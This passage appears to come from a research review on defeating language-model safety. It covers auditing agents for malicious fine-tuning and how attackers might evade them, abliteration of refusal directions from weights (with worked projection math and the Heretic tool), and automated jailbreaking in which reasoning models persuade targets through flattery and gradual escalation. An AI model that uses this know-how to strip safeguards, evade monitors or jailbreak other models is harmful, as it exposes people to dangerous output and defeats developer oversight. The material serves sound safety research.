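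Davies and colleagues tested the argument on OpenAI's service with multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright violation. Their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o correctly answered 98.4% of 61 new questions about explosives. They then added two monitors of their own, which used OpenAI's o1-mini to look for rule violations and suspicious exchanges. With both monitors on, two variants of the attack still scored 96.7% and 82.0%. The scores of two coded attacks of the kind Halawi and colleagues had used fell from 62.3% to 16.4% and from 90.2% to 34.4%.

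The experiment tested a narrower case than the argument covers. Picking one of four options conveys only two bits of information, and a useful set of instructions would need thousands. Davies and colleagues outline an extension to free-form answers, but they do not consider the attack the most practical one available. Their conclusion also applies only to screening that examines each example separately. They found that a model could learn a pattern spread over more variants, which should be harder to detect by comparing examples, but they did not test it against a detector that does this.

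### An AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

An AI that studies the whole dataset and then tests the fine-tuned model could find patterns that aren't visible in any single example. Egler, Schulman and Carlini built such an auditor from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, without training it further, in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025). The agent investigates each fine-tuning job and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10 before the customer can use the new model.

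The agent can read training examples, ask the original and fine-tuned models the same questions, and write and run code. It can also get a summary of the whole dataset from a smaller model, which helps it find a few bad examples among many. Finally, it can run a standard test of 330 harmful requests and adapt the test to an attack it suspects. For example, if the data seem to contain a trigger phrase, the agent can add that phrase to every request.

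Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on eight malicious fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, all made through OpenAI's service. Each model went through 20 audits with each set of tools. The table gives the share of malicious jobs that the auditor caught when the researchers set the threshold to allow false alarms in 1% of the harmless audits.

| Tools available to the auditor | Malicious jobs detected |
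|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 1.4% |
| Standard safety test | 19.4% |
| Reading training examples | 23.1% |
| Reading examples and questioning both models | 20.3% |
| Reading, questioning and adapted safety test | 47.7% |
| Reading, questioning, adapted test, dataset summary and running code | 56.2% |

Questioning the models was almost useless on its own because many of the malicious ones behaved well until a request took the form the attack had taught them. The auditor found clues to that form in the training data. It worked out both of Halawi and colleagues' codes from examples, wrote harmful requests in them and decoded the answers. Egler and colleagues attribute this ability to improvements in AI models since 2024.

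The best detection rate, 56.2%, depends on very few audits of harmless models. With 20 audits of each model, there were 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones. The auditor flagged the malicious model in 90 of the 160 audits, with one false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, the same auditor caught only 10. A larger set of harmless jobs would give a more reliable estimate, especially since these 100 audits covered only five datasets.

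Even a 1% false alarm rate could be a serious problem for a large service. Suppose customers submit 100,000 jobs and 100 are malicious. At the rates in the experiment, the auditor would catch 56 of the malicious jobs and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones, or roughly 18 for every attack it caught. Someone would have to review the flagged jobs, or the developer would have to turn away many honest customers.

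Some of the false alarms pointed to real defects, because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals and a thorough auditor can discover this. The auditor might also jailbreak a sound model and mistake the successful jailbreak for evidence of tampering. An auditor that is better at drawing out harmful answers can therefore raise more false alarms as well as detect more tampering.

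In a small comparison of auditor models, Sonnet 4 caught 20.3% of the malicious jobs at a 1% false alarm rate, and OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6%, when they could only inspect the training data and question the two models. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, gave suitably low scores to harmless jobs but could not get the malicious models to show their harmful behavior. Sonnet 4 was the best at drawing out that behavior, though it also gave more high scores to harmless jobs.

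Anthropic's more capable Claude Opus 4 was unsuitable as an auditor because its safeguards made it refuse to work with coded text or material about weapons of mass destruction. A developer that wants to use its strongest model as an auditor may first have to relax that model's safeguards.

More auditing made a bigger difference than the choice between Sonnet 4 and o3. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit each job separately, then gave their findings to another agent, which investigated further and set the final score. With the same two tools, this raised the detection rate at zero false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%. One audit with these tools cost about $1, and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so eleven audits would add about a tenth to a job's cost.

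The auditor caught every type of attack at least once but did worst on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The training data for this attack were number sequences from a misaligned model and contained almost nothing suspicious. The eight attacks did not include the one by Davies and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the auditor could find a pattern made up entirely of ordinary answers.

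Egler and colleagues expect attackers to defeat the auditor with data it can't understand, such as better-hidden messages or triggers that depend on a request's meaning instead of a fixed phrase. Attackers might also fill a dataset with distractions, or include text that persuades the auditor to ignore evidence of harm. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker could succeed.

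A capable attacker model could also study the defence before choosing its attack. Egler and colleagues published their auditor's code, so an attacker could test datasets against a copy and submit only one that passed. A developer could make this harder by keeping the details of its own auditor private and closing accounts that submit malicious jobs.

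## Editing refusal out of a model's weights

Someone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals without any training. A method called abliteration measures how the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, then changes the weights so that the model can no longer produce that difference. It takes a few hundred requests and no example answers.

### The residual stream and the refusal direction

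A language model keeps a list of numbers for every token it reads. At first the list depends only on the token itself. Each layer then reads the current lists, computes new ones of the same length and adds them on:

new list = old list + output of the layer

This running total is the residual stream. Layers pass information to each other only through it, and the model calculates the probabilities for the next token from its final value. If the residual stream contains 4,096 numbers, it marks a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a behaviour such as refusal may correspond to a direction in that space.

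In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a direction in 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream just before the answer would begin. They then averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Dividing this difference by its length gives the refusal direction *r*, which has a length of one:

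*r* = (harmful average − harmless average) / length of the difference

The procedure produced a candidate direction for each layer at several token positions. For each model, the researchers kept the candidate that performed best on a separate set of instructions. Erasing it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model's other behaviour had to stay much the same.

The chosen direction passed both tests in all 13 models. Erasing it made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions answer many of them, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. So the direction is necessary for refusal and enough to cause it, at least in these models. The name "refusal direction" describes only this effect. Arditi and colleagues point out that the direction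 might represent something like harm or danger, which the model detects before it refuses.

Some jailbreaks may work through the same mechanism. Arditi and colleagues added a string of odd-looking text to harmful requests, which made a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model comply. The string reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random text of the same length had little effect. They tested only one string on one model.

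### The projection, worked by hand

To erase the direction from an activation *x*, one measures how far *x* extends along *r* and subtracts that much of *r*:

*x′* = *x* − *r*(*rᵀx*)

Here *rᵀx* means multiplying the matching entries of *r* and *x* and adding up the results. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and harmful requests average (4, 5) while harmless ones average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *r* = (0.6, 0.8).

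The harmful average extends 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 along *r*. Subtracting 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) from (4, 5) leaves (0.16, −0.12). The harmless average extends 1.4 along *r*, and subtracting 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) from (1, 1) also leaves (0.16, −0.12). The averages are now the same, so later layers no longer receive the signal that separated a typical harmful request from a typical harmless one.

Doing this while the model runs means intervening at every layer. Abliteration gets the same result permanently by changing each weight matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

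*W′* = *W* − *r rᵀW*

Because *r* has length one, *rᵀr* = 1, so *rᵀW′* = *rᵀW* − *rᵀW* = 0. The new matrix's output therefore has no component along *r* for any input.

If *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and the matrix *W* has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), then *rᵀW* = (2, 3), and *r rᵀW* has rows (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4). Subtracting these from *W* gives *W′*, with rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6). For the input (1, 2), *W* produces (4, 7), whose component along *r* is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. *W′* produces (−0.8, 0.6), whose component along *r* is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

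This edit removes one of the two dimensions in the example, but only one of 4,096 in a model with that many, which helps explain why most abilities survive. But the edit also changes how the model represents harmless requests, as the shift from (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12) illustrates. Some later versions of the method reduce this side effect by first removing from *r* any part that points along the harmless average.

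Editing a 70-billion-parameter model this way cost Arditi and colleagues less than $5 in compute. They tested edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and used a classifier to judge the answers. The attack success rate was 79.2% for Qwen 7B but only 22.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. Llama's rate rose to 79.9% without its default system prompt, standing instructions that include safety rules. An attacker with the weights can leave that prompt out, so the higher figure is the relevant one.

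In the largest model of each family, MMLU scores changed by at most 1.4 points, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. TruthfulQA's questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

### One direction, several, or a spread-out mechanism

If refusal depends on one direction, a single subtraction should remove it from any model. If it depends on several, or on different mechanisms in different layers, a model might keep refusing after losing one of them.

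The latest evidence that a single direction can control refusal comes from Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They erased or added one, two, three or five directions at a time in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For refusals that came from safety training, changing one direction had nearly the full effect, and changing more added little. Even five directions could not reliably control refusals that came from an instruction to turn down every request. Several ways of calculating the single safety direction gave different directions that worked about equally well, so a direction can be sufficient without being the only one.

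In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) dispute that the refusal direction is unique. They searched for directions that control refusal using gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, instead of subtracting averages. They found cones of these directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in which none has a negative weight, and any direction inside it controls refusal. They also found independent directions, meaning that erasing one doesn't change how the model uses the others. Directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can mix signals that were separate earlier.

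These findings are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues, because one well-chosen direction can be enough to remove refusal even if many others would also work. The search also found better directions. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, erasing the difference of averages cut the TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while erasing the optimised direction cut it only to 67.9.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, take a middle position. They calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of tasks the model cannot do. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding any of them increased refusals in almost the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the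 style of the refusals. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals. The model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities, but an attacker would have little reason to care about those refusals.

"Refusal is spread out" can mean that refusal uses several directions, or that it uses one direction with sizeable values in many entries. *Refusal Steering* (2025) argues that refusal is spread over many dimensions, because the direction it calculated for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model has sizeable values in many of its entries. This is weak evidence against a single direction, because a single direction can have more than one sizeable entry, as (0.6, 0.8) does in the worked example.

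There is better evidence that refusal can also be spread across layers. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) edited 24 open models, the largest of which was Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Arditi and colleagues' method can work with edits to just two or three middle layers, but this was not enough in many newer models. In the most susceptible models, spreading the edits through the network removed up to 70 percentage points more refusal than editing the layers with the strongest signal. Refusal was spread most widely in mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2, which send each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks. If an edit weakens refusal in some of these sub-networks, others can partly make up for it.

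Hadetskyi and colleagues also removed one kind of refusal from Kimi K2 while keeping much of the rest. They calculated the direction from cybersecurity requests alone. On their own test set, refusal of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, while refusal of requests for explicit content stayed at 100%. Refusal in other categories fell to between 44% and 88%. This selective removal would not be possible if a single mechanism controlled refusal of all harmful requests, though the partial losses in other categories suggest that the categories overlap.

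The studies support a fairly narrow version of the single-direction claim. In many models of up to about 70 billion parameters, erasing one direction throughout the network stops most safety refusals. That direction is not unique, and it doesn't cover every kind of refusal. It is also less certain in larger models that a simple edit will affect the whole refusal mechanism.

### Automated search for better edits

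A person using the original method has to decide where in the model to edit and how strongly, and poor choices can leave refusals in place or damage the model. Heretic, an open-source tool that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in 2025, automates these choices. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes and tests Heretic's second version.

Heretic tries a series of edits. After each one, it counts how many answers to 100 harmful requests contain a stock refusal phrase, and it measures how much the model's behaviour on 100 harmless requests has changed. A statistical search method uses the results so far to choose the settings for the next edit. The search produces a set of edits, each a different compromise between few refusals and little change in other behaviour.

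The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's probabilities *P* for the first token of an answer and the edited model's probabilities *Q*:

KL = sum over tokens of *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*)

The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the original model gives the first a probability of 90%. If the edit lowers this to 80%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. If the edit lowers it to 70%, the divergence is about 0.12. Young accepted only edits with an average divergence of 0.1 or less.

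Arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), the default method in Heretic 2.0, fits a small added matrix to each weight matrix it targets, in the same form as a LoRA update. It doesn't calculate a refusal direction. The fitting moves the weight matrix's outputs for harmful requests towards its outputs for harmless ones, while keeping the harmless outputs nearly fixed. ARA therefore doesn't require knowing how many directions refusal occupies, provided that the added matrices are large enough to cover the mechanism.

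Heretic uses numerical optimisation to adjust numbers in formulas that people wrote. It cannot read an answer, work out why an edit failed or come up with a different kind of edit. Experiments with Heretic provide no evidence about the capability gap because they involve no attacker model. They do show that removing refusal now takes little skill. For models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, Young's searches took a median of 18 minutes on one GPU with direction-based methods and 81 minutes with ARA.

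### Five pairs of older and newer models

Weidmann reports that direction-based edits work well on older models but tend to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. If that is right, safety training may be getting harder to remove. Young tested this on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family, 9 to 23 months apart.

Young edited every model with ARA and with three direction-based methods, plus a fourth for the smallest pair. Each search had 100 attempts, and Young kept the version with the fewest refusals among those within the KL limit. The final test used 972 harmful prompts not used in the search, 772 from four public benchmarks and 200 from Young's own collection of malicious-code requests. Young used WildGuard, an AI model that classifies responses, to identify refusals.

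The changes in the table are in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model kept more of its refusals after editing.

| Older → newer model | Refusal before editing | Change after direction-based edits (average) | Refusal after ARA | Change after ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | +10.7 | 6.1% → 40.4% | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | +4.7 | 26.6% → 0.6% | −26.0 |
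| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | +36.9 | 13.3% → 10.8% | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | −1.2 | 4.9% → 4.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | +17.3 | 4.7% → 18.9% | +14.2 |

The changes ranged from −1 to +37 points for direction-based edits and from −26 to +34 for ARA. The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's account best. The two original models refused about equally often, but direction-based edits left far more refusals in the newer one, while ARA worked well on both. The larger Qwen pair is evidence against his account, because ARA lost more of its effect on the newer model than the direction-based methods did. In each of the four larger pairs, at least one method left no more refusals in the newer model than in the older one.

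Some of the increases also have explanations other than resistance to editing. Qwen3.8-27B refused 13.1 points more than its predecessor before any editing, and direction-based edits narrowed that gap to 10.7 points. For Gemma, the increase came entirely from Young's own malicious-code prompts, on which the newer model kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one. On the public benchmarks, it kept 6.8 points less.

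The results also depend on chance in the search. Young ran each search on the larger models only once, but repeated the searches on the small pair from a different random starting point. The amount of refusal left changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14.2-point increase under ARA disappeared. If results for the larger models vary about as much, only the OLMo increase stands out from that variation under both statistical assumptions Young tried, and even that result is somewhat sensitive to them.

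The refusal rates also depend on an automatic judge, WildGuard. Nobody checked its labels by hand, and nobody, including Young, had validated it on edited models. WildGuard and OLMo come from the same developer, and OLMo's training data include prompts from the dataset used for WildGuard. A second AI judge measured the OLMo increase as 32.3 points instead of 36.9, so this result doesn't depend on WildGuard alone, though both judges could make the same mistakes.

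Young also tested eight edited models that other people had already published, and four of them refused less than Young's best version of the same model. The newer OLMo model, Olmo-3.1-32B, was the best candidate for real resistance, but a published version refused only 0.7% of the prompts, compared with 10.8% for Young's. A published version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for Young's. The published versions' average ability scores stayed within one point of the original models' scores. The refusals left after Young's 100 attempts therefore reflect the limits of the search at least as much as the strength of the safety training.

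### Edits that fail or damage the model

A failed edit is poor evidence that a model resists editing, because another method may succeed. After the simplest direction-based method was applied, Gemma-4-31B refused 90.1% of Young's prompts, slightly more than before the edit. ARA reduced its refusal rate to 0.6%.

One reason for weak edits is that the Gemma and OLMo models rescale each number in a layer's output separately before adding the output to the residual stream, which can bring back part of the erased direction. In the worked example, the edited matrix produced (−0.8, 0.6), which has no component along *r*. If the model then doubles the first number, the output becomes (−1.6, 0.6), which has a component of −0.48 along *r*.

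Young corrected one direction-based method for this rescaling, and refusals fell further in all four models tested. In Gemma-4-31B they fell by another 19.9 points, but average ability dropped by 21.4 points compared with the original, and the score on one programming test dropped by 53 points. Heretic's search could not have found this correction because it only adjusts settings, and the correction required changing the formula. A capable attacker model might be able to make that kind of change, but none of these experiments included one.

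Larger models aren't consistently more resistant either. With Hadetskyi and colleagues' standard method, refusal fell by 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B but only 1.4 in Qwen3-14B. It didn't fall at all in the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large, but fell by 22.8 in Kimi K2, which is about eight times as large. They consider the type of safety training the best predictor of resistance. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the model family, because all the models trained with one of the more resistant methods were versions of Qwen3, including the highly susceptible Qwen3-8B. They also edited only a minority of each model's layers and counted refusals by matching phrases. Other tools can remove Mistral Large's refusals, but only across all subjects at once.

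The edit to Kimi K2 was less effective on requests from established benchmarks, where refusal of cybercrime requests fell only from 88% to 51%, rather than from 100% to 7%. The edited model complied less readily the more a request differed from those used to calculate the direction. The edit was meant to remove only one category of refusal, and an attacker could remove more, since publicly available versions of Kimi K2 refuse only 0% to 20% of requests in any category. Editing models of this size did little damage to their general knowledge. The largest loss on MMLU among the 24 models was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.

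General benchmarks can miss more specific damage. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) applies Heretic to a model built for military questions. Heretic made the model answer about as often as the best general-purpose models, with small performance losses of 1% to 4%. But one version still refused 49% of the requests used in the search, and its score on one specialised test fell by 16.2%, while its score on a combat medicine test hardly changed.

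Heretic's measure of damage, the divergence at the first token, would not reliably detect such losses. Across Young's edited models, it had almost no correlation with the change in ability. An edit can barely change the opening of an answer and still alter what follows. A measure that covered whole answers correlated moderately with the losses. In the 42 main edited models, average ability changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, but one of them lost 13.2 points on a programming test.

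Editing out refusal can also change a model's judgement on unrelated matters. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports that edited Gemma and Qwen models bet on a market rise more often than the originals did, by 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points, when given the same evidence. The edited Gemma models became less confident, while the edited Qwen models became more confident. None of the models, original or edited, predicted the market better than chance.

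### Compliance without competence

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, separated willingness from ability by asking three sizes of a Qwen coding model to insert a common security flaw into safe programs. The flaw lets attackers tamper with database queries, and people checked every answer that automated tools flagged. Before editing, the 14-billion-parameter model refused every request, while the 3-billion-parameter model hardly refused any. After abliteration, all three complied almost every time:

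| Model size | Successful insertions after abliteration |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 25–48% |
| 7 billion parameters | 89–90% |
| 14 billion parameters | 88–97% |

The ranges cover two collections of programs. Abliteration made a great difference for the largest model because refusal had been the only real obstacle. The smallest model was held back by limited ability, which abliteration could not improve. More capable models therefore become more dangerous when edited this way, even if the edit itself is no easier to make.

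In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) found a similar gap in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Erasing a single refusal direction while the models ran raised their average score on legitimate security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. The share of harmful requests they complied with rose from 0.10 to 0.47, though the test contained only ten such requests. Fine-tuning on legitimate security tasks raised the average score to 0.87, with harmful compliance at 0.13. The original models scored low mostly because they lacked skill at the tasks, which erasing a direction could not teach them.

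## Reasoning models that persuade other models to comply

Unlike fine-tuning and weight editing, a jailbreak changes only the target model's input, so an attacker model needs no more access than an ordinary user has. In automated jailbreaking, the attacker model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Researchers can change the attacker model and keep everything else the same, so these experiments can directly test whether a more capable AI is better at getting past safety training.

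### PAIR: a model that rewrites its own prompts

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is an early version of this loop that later studies still use. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. The attacker model writes a prompt meant to make the target model comply with a particular harmful request. The target answers, and a separate judge model decides whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, the attacker uses the prompt, answer and verdict to write an improved prompt. The attacker can see all its earlier attempts, but the target sees only the newest prompt.

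The main attacker was Mixtral 8x7B, then the leading open model. It could make 30 separate attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, with up to three prompts per attempt. PAIR succeeded on 88% of the requests against Vicuna-13B, an open model with little safety training. It succeeded on 73% against Google's Gemini Pro, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and none against Claude 2. Successful attacks on GPT-4 averaged about 24 prompts. GCG, an earlier method that searches for strings of odd-looking text, used about 256,000 queries per request and required access to the target's weights.

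The judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier. On 100 sample answers that experts had labelled, it wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones and missed 47% of the jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues accepted the misses because they wanted few false alarms. The misses lower the reported success rates, but with up to 90 answers per request, even rare false alarms can raise them.

### Four reasoning models against nine targets

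A reasoning model works through a problem in a scratchpad before it replies, which lets it plan a conversation without showing the plan to the other model. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, had four such models try to talk nine target models into giving harmful answers. The preprint came out in August 2025, and the version *Nature Communications* published in February 2026 added a second control experiment and a test of a defence.

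The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The targets were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 30B. The researchers used 70 harmful requests, ten in each of seven areas, including cybercrime, weapons and drugs. For each conversation, they put one request in the attacker's instructions, started with a greeting and let the exchange run for ten turns. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could start with harmless questions and escalate gradually.

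Each of the 4 attackers tried all 70 requests on each of the 9 targets, which made 2,520 conversations and 25,200 answers. Three judge models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, rated each answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. A 5 was reserved for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, which could have biased its ratings. However, the three researchers rated 100 randomly chosen answers themselves, and their average scores agreed closely with those of the judges. The researchers could not check whether all the harmful answers were correct.

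The conversations made a large difference. When the targets received the 70 requests directly, as a control, their average score was below 0.5. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring answers, but for only 3 requests.

Nobody steered the attackers during a conversation, but people did much of the planning beforehand. They wrote instructions that suggested persuasive strategies and explained how to respond to refusals, then improved these instructions through extensive testing. When the attackers received only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacks did not seem to work. In the full experiment, the attackers relied mainly on flattery and on presenting the request as educational or hypothetical. They were only partly autonomous, because they chose what to say and when, but people had given them most of their strategies.

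### What the 97.14% counts

Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any of the four attackers got a top-scoring answer to it from any of the nine targets at any point in the ten turns, so the rate is not the share of conversations that ended in a jailbreak.

Each request was tried in 36 conversations and needed to succeed in only one. If every conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9^36, or about 98%. A rate of 97.14% is therefore compatible with most conversations failing. Top scores were much rarer among individual answers, ranging from 2.31% of answers in drugs to 7.89% in cybercrime. Those figures understate the danger, though, because the opening turns of a gradual attack aren't meant to produce anything harmful.

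The results for individual attackers also count requests, and each attacker had nine targets to try:

| Attacker | Requests with a top score from at least one target | Average score over all answers | Refusals by targets, out of 6,300 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 70 (90.0%) | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 of 70 (87.1%) | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71.4%) | 1.70 | 801 |
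| Qwen3 235B | 9 of 70 (12.9%) | 0.55 | 2,003 |

Grok 3 Mini had the highest average because it kept asking for more detail after a target had started to comply. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped once they had a harmful answer. Qwen3 235B often revealed its strategy to the target, against its instructions, and sometimes mixed up the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

The targets differed even more. On 63 of the 70 requests, DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one attacker a top-scoring answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B did so on 50 each, GPT-4o on 43, o4-mini on 24 and Llama 3.1 70B on 23. Claude 4 Sonnet did so on only 2, across 280 conversations with the same four attackers. These figures are much more informative than the 97.14% about how well safety training held in a particular model.

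In the second control experiment, the researchers gave the attacker's instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before replying, and had it attack all nine targets with ten of the requests. Only 4 of 900 answers got the top score, and the average was 0.89, less than half of DeepSeek-R1's. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate, but one non-reasoning attacker and ten requests are weak evidence for this. Reasoning may well help, but it clearly wasn't enough by itself, since Qwen3 235B, which does reason, had a lower average than DeepSeek-V3.

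### The attacker's own refusals

A model can only serve as an attacker if it is capable of the attack and does not refuse to carry it out. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had obtained harmful material and withdrew from the conversation, citing ethical or safety concerns. Its own safety training protected the target from further attack, but only after the target had given a harmful answer.

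Many safety-trained models refuse to help with jailbreaking. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) describes jailbreaking one of these models first and then using it to attack others. The prompts that turned one model into an attacker also worked on almost all the other hosted models. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were strong attackers, and an attacker could jailbreak a copy of itself. Fine-tuning or abliteration can remove an open-weight attacker's refusals more permanently. A misaligned AI that attacked another model on its own initiative would have no such refusals to overcome.

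Refusals complicate research on the capability gap because a very capable model that refuses to attack looks like a weak attacker. To compare models fairly, researchers must first remove the refusals.

### Whether a more capable attacker does better

Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of models becomes better at undermining the safety training of earlier ones. Their four attackers are too few to establish this trend. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues looked for it in more than 600 pairs of attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025).

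The researchers used 22 open models as attackers, removed their refusals with LoRA fine-tuning on about 1,500 harmful examples, and checked that their general abilities had stayed comparable. The 29 targets ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to OpenAI's o3, and included closed models from Google and Anthropic. The attackers used four methods, including PAIR and one that escalates over several turns, on 50 requests from HarmBench. For each attacker and target, the researchers took the method that worked best and counted a request as answered if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded. A judge that played no part in the attacks scored the answers.

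More capable models were both better attackers and harder targets. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. The highest success rate that any attacker reached against a target fell gradually as the target's MMLU-Pro score approached the best attacker's score of about 62%, then dropped rapidly once the target's score was higher.

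To describe both effects at once, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve for each target and took the median of the fitted lines:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The logit of a proportion *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of its odds. Each model's score is its share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, so the capability gap is positive when the attacker scores higher and negative when the target does. The slope of 1.73 determines how quickly success changes with the gap, and −0.79 determines the success rate when the two models are equally capable.

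Suppose the attacker scores 60% and the target 40%. The logit of 0.6 is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and the logit of 0.4 is −0.405, so the gap is 0.81. The curve gives 1.73 × 0.81 − 0.79 = 0.61, which converts to a success rate of 1/(1 + e^−0.61), or about 65%. If the models swap roles, the gap is −0.81 and the curve gives −2.19, which converts to a success rate of about 10%.

| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Predicted success rate |
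|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 31% |
| 40% | 60% | −0.81 | 10% |

An attacker succeeds on half the requests when the capability gap is about 0.46, meaning that its odds of answering an MMLU-Pro question correctly are about 1.6 times the target's. But an equally capable attacker still gets harmful answers to nearly a third of the requests, and a clearly less capable one succeeds on some. The chance of success falls as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker, but the curve has no point at which the target becomes safe.

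The researchers also tested the curve on models they had not used to fit it. The Qwen2.5 curve closely matched the results for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, all of which were more capable than every attacker. Other families needed their own curves. Llama 3 models were harder to jailbreak than Qwen2.5 models at the same gap, which Panfilov and colleagues attributed to stronger safeguards.

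An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, than with its scores in science and engineering. This would make sense if the attacks depend on persuasion, though a multiple-choice test doesn't measure persuasiveness, and models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all. The judge inside the attack loop mattered less. When the researchers swapped judges but kept the same attacker, the success rate over 25 attempts hardly changed. A better judge only helped pick out the best prompt.

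### Capability and safety training in the target

The capability-gap claim is better supported for attackers than for targets. The attackers had all gone through a similar procedure to remove their refusals, and they faced the same set of targets. The targets, however, had whatever safety training their developers gave them. Newer and more capable models may have had more of it, in which case some of their resistance would come from that extra training rather than their capability.

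Four early Llama models, the three Llama 2-Chat models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, were far harder to jailbreak than their MMLU-Pro scores would predict, even for much more capable attackers. The median line excludes them. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the Llama 2 models were too ready to refuse, sometimes turning down harmless requests, and that the Llama 3 model had probably been trained on attacks. Later Llama models were not unusually resistant.

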